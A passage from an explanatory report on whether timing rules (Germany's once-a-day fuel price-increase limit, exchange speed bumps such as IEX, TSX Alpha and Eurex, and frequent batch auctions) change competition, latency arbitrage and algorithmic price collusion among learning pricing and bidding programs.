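where $c$ is the cost of the fuel, $\tau$ measures how inconvenient it is to drive to the other station, and $\lambda$ is the share of customers who are price-sensitive. Using weekday prices from February 2026 and an assumed cost of €1.50, Siemroth inferred that this share was 74% at 7 a.m., when many people need fuel for work. It was set at 100% at 7 p.m., the cheapest hour. These figures give prices of about €1.88 and €1.78.

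If a station has to charge the same price in both hours, and they are equally busy, the relevant share is the average, 87%. The price is then €1.823, slightly below the €1.830 average of the two separate prices. A rule that stops stations from charging captive customers more can thus lower the average price a little. Siemroth found that allowing increases at 11 a.m. would work best because stations would then keep one price all day. They would avoid cutting prices for evening drivers because the cut would carry over into the next morning, when stations earn most from commuters.

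Noon is only an hour later, but actual prices have been far from flat. With the shares that Siemroth inferred, preventing this kind of price discrimination could lower the average price by at most about 0.7 cents, and in this model a once-a-day limit can never raise it. Something the model leaves out must therefore explain an increase of 5 or 6 cents, and a poor choice of hour can't be the main reason.

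Drivers' habits are a more likely explanation, at least for the first weeks. Many drivers had learned to fill up in the early evening, and Haucap suggested allowing the increase at around 8 p.m. partly so that they wouldn't have to change. Once price-sensitive drivers move to the late morning, stations have less reason to compete for those who still buy in the afternoon. Jung and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Denter (2026) showing that the rule can leave expected average prices unchanged or raise them.

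The same habits affect how much the increase costs drivers. Researchers have the price at every station for every minute, but not how much fuel people bought at each price. If enough drivers now buy before noon, drivers on average pay less than the average posted price. Someone who has to refuel on a long afternoon drive can't do that and may pay considerably more.

### What the fuel data cannot show about algorithms

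German stations report their prices but not how they set them. Jung and colleagues compared brands, regions and times of day, but did not separate stations that use pricing software from those that don't. Their results therefore can't show whether the rule affects prices set by algorithms differently from prices set by people.

Assad and colleagues identified stations that used pricing software partly by how often they changed prices and how quickly they reacted to rivals. The noon rule altered both at every station, so this method would no longer work well on new data. Researchers could instead classify stations by how they behaved before April 2026 and then compare how their margins changed. If the rule disrupts collusion between algorithms, margins should have risen less than elsewhere, or fallen, where neighbouring stations both used software.

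Comparing isolated stations with those that have nearby competitors would also help explain the increase. An isolated station has nobody to collude with, so an equally large increase there would point to wholesale costs or drivers' habits. A larger increase where stations compete would make weaker competition a more likely cause.

Two weeks is also far too short to show what programs will learn. Each station had only about 14 chances to raise its price, whereas the Q-learning programs in the standard simulations need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Stations' programs may learn faster, but people almost certainly planned or programmed the first-day jump in advance. The change in Perth took about three years, or roughly 1,100 daily prices, and experienced managers could direct it. A fuel market could therefore look competitive in its first year under a timing rule, and its stations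 could still learn to coordinate later.

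## What have speed bumps changed on exchanges?

A speed bump can protect a posted offer from traders with faster connections, but only if it delays those traders longer than it delays updates to the offer. Prices have improved on some exchanges that adopted speed bumps, but researchers disagree about the effect on the market as a whole. None of the studies below tested whether speed bumps affect collusion.

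### A race measured in microseconds

Suppose a trading firm is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. A faster trader's order reaches the exchange 50 microseconds after the news and buys all the shares at the old price, gaining $50 at the firm's expense. The firm's cancellation arrives at 60 microseconds, too late to stop the trade. This is called latency arbitrage. The trader knew nothing the firm didn't and profited by being 10 microseconds faster.

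If the exchange adds a delay of 350 microseconds, the result depends on which messages it delays:

| Messages delayed | Purchase takes effect after | Cancellation takes effect after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 microseconds | 60 microseconds | Trader buys at the old price |
| All | 400 microseconds | 410 microseconds | Trader buys at the old price |
| Purchases only | 400 microseconds | 60 microseconds | Firm cancels in time |

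If an exchange delays everyone equally, traders race to reach the start of the delay, and their messages still arrive in the same order. Exempting cancellations from the delay protects the firm, and in this example any delay longer than 10 microseconds would be enough.

Such races are common. Aldridge cites a study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), which used London Stock Exchange messages, including failed orders, and found that races last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, a University of Melbourne review by Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), reports the same team's estimate that effective spreads would be 17% lower in a market without latency arbitrage, such as a batch auction. The effective spread measures trading costs from the prices traders actually get, while the quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling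 prices on display.

### What IEX delays and what it doesn't

IEX's delay is often called symmetric because every incoming order has to pass through it. Orders enter at a site in Secaucus, New Jersey, and travel through 61,625 metres of coiled optical fibre to IEX's computers in Weehawken. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel through the fibre, and the rest of the route brings the total delay to 350 microseconds.

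But IEX receives other exchanges' prices without this delay and uses them to update pegged orders, which are hidden orders whose prices automatically follow the best prices across all exchanges. Suppose IEX's computers need 200 microseconds to update a pegged order. A trader who arrived after 50 microseconds could still trade at the old price, but the coil delays the trader's arrival to 400 microseconds, when the order already has its new price.

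The coil does not help an ordinary displayed offer, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in its order approving the exchange, *Findings, Opinion, and Order of the Commission* (2016). The owner of a displayed offer has to send a cancellation through the same fibre as everyone else. Aramian and Comerton-Forde therefore classify IEX's delay as asymmetric in practice. The exemption could affect much of IEX's business, since *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) reports that hidden orders made up about 80% of trading on the exchange.

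IEX also delays the messages it sends back to traders. An investor who buys shares there can then buy more at other exchanges before traders who follow IEX's own data feed learn about the first purchase.

### Delays that spare the firms posting offers

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds on 21 September 2015. Firms could post or cancel an offer without the delay if they paid a higher fee and the offer was large enough, which meant at least 500 or 700 shares for most stocks.

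This exemption protects firms from more than latency arbitrage. Suppose a pension fund wants 5,000 shares and no single exchange has that many on offer. The fund splits its order and tries to make the parts reach every exchange at the same moment, but it can't time the part it sends to Alpha because the delay there is random. A fast firm on Alpha may see the fund's purchases elsewhere and cancel its own offer before that part gets through. The fund wasn't attempting latency arbitrage, but it now has to look for the remaining shares at a higher price. IEX's outgoing delay helps such an investor, while Alpha's incoming delay hurts it.

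In June 2019, Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began delaying orders that accept an existing offer. It started with options on French and German shares, and in August 2020 it extended the delay to all its options on single shares and on the DAX, Germany's main share index.

| Exchange | Length of delay | What the exchange delays | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | 350 microseconds | All incoming orders | Its own updates to pegged orders |
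| TSX Alpha | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | Most incoming orders | Posting and cancelling large offers |
| Eurex | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Orders that accept an offer | Posting and cancelling offers |

### Why regulators allowed some delays and hesitated over others

American exchanges are not allowed to discriminate unfairly between customers, which is a problem for any delay that spares some customers. In 2012 the exchange Nasdaq PHLX proposed a five-millisecond delay for orders that accept an offer, but withdrew the plan before the SEC ruled on it.

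IEX's application drew 474 comments. Critics complained that the delay would favour hidden orders over displayed ones, which other investors need to see what prices are available. The SEC replied that any customer could use pegged orders, that nobody could pay to skip the delay, and that the delay had the narrow purpose of keeping pegged prices accurate. IEX originally planned to exempt its own service for forwarding orders to other exchanges from the delay. After competitors objected, it changed the design so that its service would face the same delay as theirs.

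The SEC also had to decide whether traders elsewhere must respect IEX's prices. The American order protection rule generally bars an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than one immediately available on another exchange. The SEC decided that a price still counts as immediately available if the delay in reaching it is too short to impair fair access. According to the law firm Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*, the SEC's staff accepted delays of up to one millisecond because orders travelling between exchanges already faced longer ones.

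Canada's regulator was stricter with Alpha, approving its random delay only on condition that Alpha's prices lost the equivalent protection, so brokers no longer had a specific duty to send orders there. In the United States, the SEC's staff approved a Chicago Stock Exchange delay in October 2017 that would have exempted selected firms posting visible offers. The commissioners put that approval on hold eight days later.

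The dispute resumed when IEX proposed an options exchange with a similar delay. The SEC approved the proposal in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a leading high-speed trading firm, went to court, arguing that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

On 29 May 2026, a federal appeals court rejected Citadel's challenge to the SEC's approval of IEX's options exchange (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). The court found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's system targets it accurately (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, 2026). The ruling cleared the way for IEX to open the exchange later in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue*, 2026).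 But the court judged only whether the SEC had enough evidence for its decision, which is an easier test to meet than showing that a delay makes trading cheaper.

### Did trading become cheaper?

Two studies of TSX Alpha's speed bump reached different conclusions. Chen and colleagues compared 232 Canadian shares in the ten weeks before and after it was introduced. Across the four largest exchanges, the quoted spread rose by 0.24 cents, or roughly 7% from an average of about 3.5 cents, and the effective spread rose by 0.17 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at the displayed prices would have paid about $2.40 more.

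Their data also show how this could have happened. Before the change, when a burst of orders used up everything on offer at the best price, traders obtained 85% of the shares displayed on Alpha. After the change they obtained only 34%, because firms cancelled the rest first. Firms on Alpha lost less to price moves just after a trade (2.1 cents a share instead of 2.9), while firms on the other exchanges lost more (3.7 cents instead of 3.5) and then widened their spreads.

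Alpha changed its fees on the day it introduced the delay, and began paying traders who accepted offers. To separate the effects of the two changes, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly identical fees and no delay. Firms posting offers earned about the same on both exchanges when Alpha had no exempt offers on display, and about half a cent a share more on Alpha when it did. This is good evidence that the exemption benefited firms on Alpha. The evidence that it raised costs across the whole market is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing Canada before and after the change, though similar American shares showed no such increase.

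*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) used confidential regulatory data covering all Canadian exchanges and found no material change in market-wide trading costs, relative to either the past or similar American shares. If anything, effective spreads narrowed slightly. The average trade on Alpha grew from 150 to 260 shares, probably because of the minimum size for exempt offers. Institutional investors who used Alpha heavily had more of their orders filled, but at slightly higher cost.

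Anderson and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they could see which trading desk sent each order, and so could identify small investors more reliably. That could explain why the two studies disagree about where small investors traded, but not why they disagree about spreads. Anderson and colleagues also left out the month around the change, but Chen and colleagues got similar results when they used a full year of data. The choice of dates therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

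Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps benefit the exchanges that adopt them, but that their effect on whole markets is unsettled. The most encouraging evidence comes from a study by France's financial regulator of French options that traded both on Eurex and on Euronext, a rival exchange without the delay. After Eurex introduced its delay, spreads there narrowed and more contracts were on offer. Euronext improved too, although a theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon (2020) had predicted that fast traders would move to the undelayed exchange and make trading there more expensive. For options that traded only on Eurex, the quoted spread narrowed but the effective spread didn't change significantly.

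Aquis, a European exchange, tried something close to an infinite delay in 2016, when it banned firms trading with their own money from accepting offers. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite Qu (2023), which found that spreads fell by 11%. Aquis later lifted the ban because orders were taking longer to trade and, it said, customers had come to care more about quickly finding someone to trade with.

### Why small exchanges can't settle the question

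Alpha's market share fell to about 4% just after the change and recovered to 8% or 9% by December 2015. IEX's share was 2.1% when Aramian and Comerton-Forde wrote their review. If an exchange with 5% of all trading cut its costs by a tenth and nothing changed elsewhere, average costs across the market would fall by only half a percent, which an ordinary change in volatility could easily hide.

A large effect across the market must therefore come mostly from what happens on other exchanges. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2020) found that American spreads narrowed after IEX introduced its delay. This is encouraging, but many other things can affect the 98% of trading elsewhere.

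Results from a small exchange are also weak evidence of what would happen if every exchange adopted the same delay. Firms on Alpha could avoid large orders because they saw trades on undelayed exchanges first, and fast traders can avoid a delay by trading elsewhere. Both would be harder if all exchanges had the same rule, so a delay that raised costs on one small exchange could conceivably lower them when applied everywhere.

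### A laboratory race

Firms rarely disclose what they spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, recreated the race with 56 students at the University of Toronto. Most were in groups of three. Before the race, the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. In each round, the first student whose order arrived won 100 coins, unless a computer, playing the firm that had posted the offer, cancelled that offer first.

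The computer took five seconds on average to cancel, as did a student's order without any investment. Spending everything cut a student's average to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the group. The experimenters then added delays averaging one, three or five seconds. These are the average shares of their coins that students spent on speed:

| | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
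| No delay | 75% | – |
| Delay for students and computer | 75% | 71% |
| Delay for students only | 60% | 59% |

Delaying everyone had no statistically significant effect. A delay that exempted the computer reduced spending by about a fifth. When that delay was fixed, lengthening it from one second to five reduced spending by roughly another 10 percentage points.

The theory behind the experiment shows why some spending remained. If a fixed delay of $D$ seconds applies only to the students, a student's chance of winning is

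$$e^{-D/5}\times\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+0.2}$$

The first part is the chance that the computer hasn't cancelled by the time the delay ends. The second is the student's chance of winning the race that follows. Each $\lambda$ is one divided by a student's average arrival time, and 0.2 is one divided by the computer's.

Suppose full investment cuts a student's average arrival time to 1.25 seconds, and both rivals have invested fully. Without a delay, investing raises the third student's chance of winning from 10% to 31%. That gain is worth about 21 coins, and the investment costs at most 20. With a five-second delay, the offer is still available only 37% of the time, so the same investment is worth about 8 coins. The delay makes speed less valuable, but the fastest student still gets any offer that remains.

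Real delays are much longer relative to the race. If a firm took 60 microseconds on average to cancel, the formula implies that only about 0.3% of its outdated offers would remain uncancelled after a 350-microsecond delay. Even so, firms might keep spending on speed if they could use it on exchanges without a delay.

The theory also predicted that a random delay for everyone would increase spending, but the students' choices showed no such increase. Real traders facing random delays can send many copies of the same order and hope that one gets a short delay, as Chen and colleagues note, but the students could not.

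### What the exchange evidence says about collusion

These studies measured spreads, trading costs, trade sizes and investment in speed. They didn't test for collusion, and narrower spreads could simply mean that firms lose less to latency arbitrage.

Firms can also earn more without colluding. Those with exempt offers on Alpha kept more from each trade, much as they would if they had agreed to keep spreads wide. In Chen and colleagues' simpler explanation, a firm that is the only one posting the best price trades first, so it can't watch other exchanges before deciding whether to cancel. Each firm therefore has its own reason to match the best price instead of beating it.

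Testing for collusion would require checking whether rivals punish a firm that narrows its spread, and whether a longer delay makes that punishment less of a threat. Existing speed bumps would do little to slow retaliation. Eurex doesn't delay new offers, and Alpha exempts large ones, so firms there can respond to a better offer almost as quickly as before. IEX does delay new offers, but 350 microseconds is far too short to matter to patient firms.

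In other markets, as on exchanges, a delay matters when it changes who can respond before whom. In latency arbitrage, both sides react to the same outside news, so delaying them equally leaves their order unchanged. But a shop that retaliates is reacting to its rival's price cut, so even an equal delay gives the rival longer to profit from the cut, as long as the platform hides the new price until it takes effect.

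## Do batch auctions make collusion harder or easier?

A batch auction that hides orders stops traders from reacting to each other until the batch has cleared, so a firm that undercuts its rivals can count on at least one batch of extra sales. But its rivals can retaliate in the next batch, often a fraction of a second later, so batching does little to deter patient firms from colluding. Whether learning programs end up colluding in auctions depends heavily on how they learn, how many compete and what they find out after each auction.

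### How a batch clears

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges replace the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous. The same economists' *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions* specifies that orders are sealed, so traders can't see each other's orders before the auction closes. The exchange then executes all trades at the single price that lets the most shares change hands.

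Suppose three buyers and three sellers send orders during one interval. The first buyer wants 300 shares at up to $10.05 each, the second 200 at up to $10.03 and the third 400 at up to $10.01. The first seller offers 200 shares at $10.00 or more each, the second 400 at $10.03 or more and the third 300 at $10.06 or more.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
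| $10.00 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.01 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.03 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| $10.04 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| $10.05 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| $10.06 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The auction clears at $10.03. The first two buyers get everything they wanted, the seller with the lowest offer sells all 200 shares, and the second seller sells 300 of its 400. In a continuous order book, the prices would depend on who came first. If the $10.00 offer was already in the book when the first buyer arrived, that buyer and seller would trade 200 shares at $10.00, but if the buyer arrived before the offer, they would trade at $10.05.

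Batching also helps the firm in the speed-bump example, which was offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raised their value to $10.05. The firm now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, fast traders have to compete on price, because arriving first no longer wins the shares. If two of them each bid for all 1,000 shares, one at $10.03 and the other at $10.04, supply and demand balance at $10.04, and the firm loses $10 instead of $50.

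### How long should a batch last?

Speed still matters when an interval ends between two traders' orders. Mavroudis and Melton (2019), in *Libra*, work out how often this happens. Suppose one trader is slower than another by a time $t$, and news arrives at a random moment in an interval of length $L$. The interval ends between their two orders with probability $t/L$, and then the faster trader wins. Otherwise both orders land in the same batch, and if they offer the same price, each trader wins half the time. The slower trader's chance of winning is therefore

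$$\frac{L-t}{2L}$$

For a trader who is one millisecond slower, this gives:

| Length of batch | Slower trader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0% |
| 2 milliseconds | 25% |
| 3 milliseconds | 33% |
| 10 milliseconds | 45% |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% |

The gap between the two traders' chances of winning is $t/L$, so doubling the interval halves the advantage of speed. The first increases in the interval bring most of the benefit. If one trader is only 10 microseconds faster and the interval is a tenth of a second, that trader wins 0.01 percentage points more often, which is worth half a cent in a race for $50.

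A random delay of up to two milliseconds is less effective than a two-millisecond batch. Mavroudis and Melton put the slower trader's chance of winning under the random delay at 25% too, but the steps in their own calculation give 12.5%, because the slower trader wins only half of the races that the delay makes even.

Their own design starts the clock when the first order arrives instead of at fixed times. If a batch lasts at least a millisecond, a trader who is one millisecond slower than the first always gets into it. The exchange then shuffles the traders into a random sequence and passes their orders to an ordinary order book, instead of clearing them at one price. A foreign-exchange market owned by Refinitiv adopted the design and tried batches of one to ten milliseconds. Making the batches ten times longer increased the number of races by less than half, which suggests that most traders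 who race each other are only a millisecond or so apart. Melton worked for Refinitiv, and the published charts leave out some of their scales for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

Proposals for the best interval between auctions differ widely. *AHEAD* (Derchu, Guillot and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budish and colleagues put the minimum at about 100 milliseconds, long enough to make races for speed pointless. Jusselin and colleagues, who wanted prices to reflect a share's value as accurately as possible, arrived at a few minutes. Du and Zhu tied the best length to how often new information arrives.

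A longer batch collects more orders, so a single unusual order moves the price less. Jagannathan's *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, while one-minute batches made price crashes much less severe. However, traders would have sent different orders if they had known they were in a batch auction. With one-minute batches, they would also have to wait up to a minute to learn whether they had traded, while prices elsewhere kept moving.

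### Do batches make trading cheaper?

Most of the evidence in favour of batch auctions comes from calculations about markets that don't use them. One example is Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's estimate of how much spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, would narrow in London. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (Mastrolia and Xu, 2024) summarises several others. Wah and Wellman (2013) simulated a market with fast and slow traders, and found that the fast ones widened spreads by exploiting outdated offers. Graf and colleagues (2024) used data from Germany's continuous electricity market to estimate that batch auctions there would reduce the amount of electricity traded, but also make trading cost less and prices less noisy.

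Results from actual batch auctions are less favourable. According to the same summary, Zhang and Ibikunle (2023) found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced what firms lost to better-informed traders, but relative spreads widened and prices became less efficient. If firms lost less but charged more, they must have kept more of each trade. Collusion could explain this, but so could higher costs of another kind or a lack of competitors.

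In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. An order starts an auction, other traders have a short time to join, and the exchange clears all their orders together. Cboe and the London Stock Exchange's Turquoise both hold such auctions. Traders can use the continuous market instead, so the results depend partly on who chooses to take part. The effects could be quite different if everyone had to use batch auctions.

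Taiwan's 2020 switch from batch auctions to continuous trading avoids this problem because it changed the main market for everyone. But the pandemic disrupted markets that year, so simply comparing trading costs before and after the switch would be unreliable.

### From one batch to the next

Batching may hinder collusion because it hides a price cut from rivals until the interval ends. Suppose two trading firms both keep their selling prices two cents above the competitive level, and one decides to undercut. In a continuous order book, the other can see the better offer and match it within microseconds, perhaps before anyone has traded. In a sealed batch, the undercutting firm sells first to everyone who buys in that interval, before its rival can respond.

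That gain is tiny compared with what the firm could lose in later batches. By the lag formula, about three billion firms selling identical goods could still collude if batches ran every tenth of a second and the discount rate were 10% a year. Even with one-minute batches, several million firms could collude.

Batching could help firms collude, because it makes their programs act at the same moments and gives them all the same public result to respond to. If that result is noisy, longer batches might help them more.

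However, acting at the same moments doesn't always lead to collusion. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of programs that set prices simultaneously in the standard two-firm market ends up close to the competitive price almost all the time. These programs only have to learn to avoid any price that has almost always earned less than some other price would have.

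The proof rules out prices one after another. Take the two firms from the leader-and-follower example, where each firm's most profitable price is 1/2 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If neither can charge more than 2, the most profitable price is never above 1, so any higher price earns less than a price of 1. Once both programs stop using those higher prices, the same reasoning rules out prices above 0.75, and then prices above 0.69. The limit keeps falling towards the competitive price of 0.667, and a similar argument rules out prices that are too low.

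Many standard learning methods belong to this class, including some that can remember past prices. Q-learning does not, because it counts future profits. A Q-learning program can keep choosing a price that earns less today if it estimates that undercutting would reduce later profits. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main limit of their result, since sufficiently clever programs will also look ahead. A weaker and more common requirement is that a program do at least as well in the long run as it would have with any single fixed price. This isn't enough to prevent collusion, since Nisan and Zerah describe programs that meet the requirement and still charge arbitrarily high prices.

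### Learning to bid

The simulations closest to a batch auction involve programs that bid against each other for a single item. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares two formats. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Bidders collude by keeping their bids low, at the seller's expense.

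Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, in which two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They had no memory of past auctions and learned only whether they had won. In a single first-price or second-price auction, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. In the second-price auctions, the programs bid 0.95 and the seller earned 0.95. In the first-price auctions, the seller earned only 0.24 on average, and the bidders captured about 79% of the gap between their competitive profit and the most they could have earned by colluding.

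Suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, experiments and eventually bids 0.35 too. Now each earns 0.325, which is less than either remembers earning at 0.30, so both gradually lower their bids again. In a second-price auction, bids don't fall in this way, because a winner can't save money by bidding less.

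Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped experimenting, and first-price bids stayed low. This suggests that the low bids didn't arise just because the programs stopped experimenting too soon, though each program experimented only 0.1% of the time in this test.

The test of Nisan and Zerah gives a similar contrast for these auctions. In the second-price auction, a bid of 0.95 earns more than a bid of 0.05 whatever the rival bids. Once both programs have dropped 0.05, a bid of 0.95 also earns more than 0.10 against every remaining bid, and so on until only 0.95 is left. In the first-price auction, the test rules out no bids. Against a rival that bids 0.95, every lower bid earns zero, so none of them is strictly worse than another, and 0.95 earns very little against a low bid. Programs that reliably compete in the standard pricing market could therefore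 still collude in a first-price auction.

The seller can raise bids by giving bidders more information. Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the first-price auction but told each program the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and revise all their estimates at once. After both moved from 0.30 to 0.35, their revised estimates showed that 0.30 would now lose, so they did not return to it. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

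Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the extra information could backfire if bidders used programs with memory. Such programs might learn bid rotation, in which bidders take turns winning at a low price and punish anyone who wins out of turn. Rotation is easier to sustain in a second-price auction, the format in which simple programs competed. With these 19 possible bids, it requires a discount factor of at least 0.63 in a first-price auction but only 0.03 in a second-price auction, where the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only the other's low bid. A rival that tried to take its turn would have to pay 0.95.

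### How well the auction results hold up

The difference between first-price and second-price auctions may be specific to one set of programs. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, revised March 2026) varied ten features of the auction and the programs together over 1,024 simulations. The seller's average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that chance could easily explain. The number of bidders mattered much more. Revenue averaged about 0.73 with two bidders and 0.90 with four.

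Rawat's estimates suggest that the average over many settings does not hide a large effect in the particular case that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied. For two patient bidders that revise only the estimate for the bid they have just made, Rawat's results imply that first-price revenue is about 0.02 lower, not 0.71 lower. This calculation ignores any effects that appear only when three or more features combine.

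Differences in exploration might explain much of the discrepancy. Rawat's programs began by bidding at random and reduced their exploration over most of the simulation, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs explored only 2.5% of the time at the start. However, Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs also tried every bid early on because their initial estimates of each bid's payoff were unrealistically high. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs in pricing markets don't collude if they explore enough.

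The evidence on feedback is also mixed. In Rawat's simulations, revenue was about 0.07 higher when programs revised only the estimate for their latest bid than when they revised all their estimates, the opposite of the earlier result. Letting programs remember the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 0.04, so there was no sign that this information helped them collude on average. Rawat measured revenue but did not test for punishment, and avoids calling low bids collusion.

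Other kinds of program change the ranking again. When the bidders used LinUCB, a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain, first-price auctions earned about 0.10 less than second-price ones. When the bidders had to spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as many advertisers' programs do, first-price auctions earned more. An exchange couldn't safely choose a format based on one kind of learner.

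A batch auction partly resembles both formats. In the example with six traders, the seller who asked for $10.00 received $10.03, and would have received the same if it had asked for $10.02. For that seller, the auction works like a second-price auction. The seller who asked for $10.03 helped to set the price. Asking for $10.04 would have raised the price by at least a cent but reduced that seller's sales from 300 shares to 100. Large firms are more likely to be in this position, so if the first-price results carry over at all, they are most relevant to markets with a few dominant firms.

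Banchio and Skrzypacz, like Rawat, studied auctions with a single seller that never adjusts its behaviour. A direct test would have several learning programs post both buying and selling prices, first in a batch auction and then in a continuous order book. The programs would need the same number of updates in each market, and the researchers would then have to force one program to narrow its spread to see whether the others punished it.

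### Closing times and what traders can see

A fixed closing time can give traders a new reason to compete over timing. Mastrolia and Xu modelled an auction in which a trader could see other orders arrive before sending its own. The trader did best by waiting until just before the close, when it had the most information and could move the price most effectively. If it had misjudged the share's value, waiting pushed the price further from that value. An unpredictable closing time, or a fee that rises for later orders, encouraged the trader to act sooner. The London Stock Exchange adds a random period of up to 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions, and Cboe's periodic auctions can close at any moment within 100 milliseconds.

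The model has only one strategic trader, so it can't show how random closing affects collusion. But if orders are visible, random closing might make collusion easier by discouraging late orders, which distort prices in the model but also let a firm undercut a colluding rival before it can respond. Suppose an auction lasts exactly 100 milliseconds and a rival needs one millisecond to respond to a better offer. A firm can undercut in the last half-millisecond, when it is too late for its rival to match. If the auction instead closes at a random moment within the 100 milliseconds, the firm's offer goes unmatched only if the close comes less than a millisecond later. The chance of that is about 1%, whichever moment the firm chooses.

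Sealing the orders avoids this conflict, since nobody can match an offer they can't see. Traders would still have some reason to wait for outside news, so a random close could remain useful. But it wouldn't stagger the programs' updates, because all the orders in a batch take effect together no matter when the batch closes. Programs could still raise their prices at the same time.

*Optimal Rebate Design* (Mastrolia and Xu, 2026) suggests paying rebates to firms that post prices in an auction, partly to get them to reveal their orders earlier. The model assumes that everyone can see orders as they arrive. In such an auction, early orders help the price settle near the share's value, but they also give rivals time to match a better offer.

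The hybrid design of Derchu and colleagues might expose undercutting even more. After each auction, traders can keep dealing at the auction price until one of them triggers a new auction by committing a minimum volume. A firm that wanted to offer a better price would have to trigger an auction first, which would alert its rivals.

The exchange also has to decide what to publish after clearing. Small traders can learn most of what they need from hindsight using the clearing price alone. If the price clears at $10.03, someone who asked $10.05 for 10 shares and sold nothing can see that asking less than $10.03 would have succeeded. A large firm can't be so sure, because a different order from it would have changed the clearing price. The exchange could privately tell large firms what they would have earned at other prices, but if there were only two of them, each could probably work out the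 other's order from that information. Publishing every order with the trader's name would reveal much more, and colluding firms could see exactly whom to punish.

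## How do learning traders come to collude, and could a delay stop them?

In simulations, trading programs learn to earn more than they would under competition. Some punish rivals that trade aggressively, while others avoid aggressive trading because unlucky results led them to undervalue it. A long enough delay could weaken the punishment, but it would do little about the learning bias, which doesn't depend on how rivals react. Most of these studies didn't vary delays, so much of what we can conclude from them about timing rules is inference.

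### What informed traders gain by holding back

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two Q-learning programs that know more than the rest of the market. In each round, the programs learn the true value of a security that expires at the end of the round, such as an option about to mature, and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders at the same time. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets one price for everyone. Inattentive investors also trade, but they ignore the news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above.

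Suppose both programs learn that the security is worth 12 cents more than others expect, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. Leaving noise aside, these are the results:

| | Each program buys | Price rises by | Price is still too low by | Each program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 shares | 8 cents | 4 cents | $16.00 |
| Collusion index of 0.75 | 350 shares | 7 cents | 5 cents | $17.50 |
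| Full collusion | 300 shares | 6 cents | 6 cents | $18.00 |

Colluding here means buying less, so that the price stays further below the true value and each share earns more. But each program can earn more by buying more while its rival holds back. If one program buys 300 shares, the other earns the most by buying 450, which earns it $20.25 and leaves its rival with $13.50.

With little noise, Dou and colleagues' programs reached an index of about 0.75 and earned roughly 10% more than they would have under competition. In the example, the same index raises profits by only 9% but raises the pricing error by 25%.

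Dou and colleagues found that more collusion went with less accurate prices and lower liquidity, meaning that the market maker had to absorb more of each random order. This was true whether the collusion came from punishment or from the learning bias. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 units a round and the inattentive investors lost about 108. If those profits were 10% above the competitive level, the investors would still have lost about 98 to programs that competed.

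### Punishing an aggressive trade

Each program bases its order on the security's current value and on the last round's value and price. If the last price moved strongly towards the true value, somebody probably traded aggressively. In the low-noise market, random orders were only about a thousandth the size of a program's typical order, so the price was good evidence of aggressive trading.

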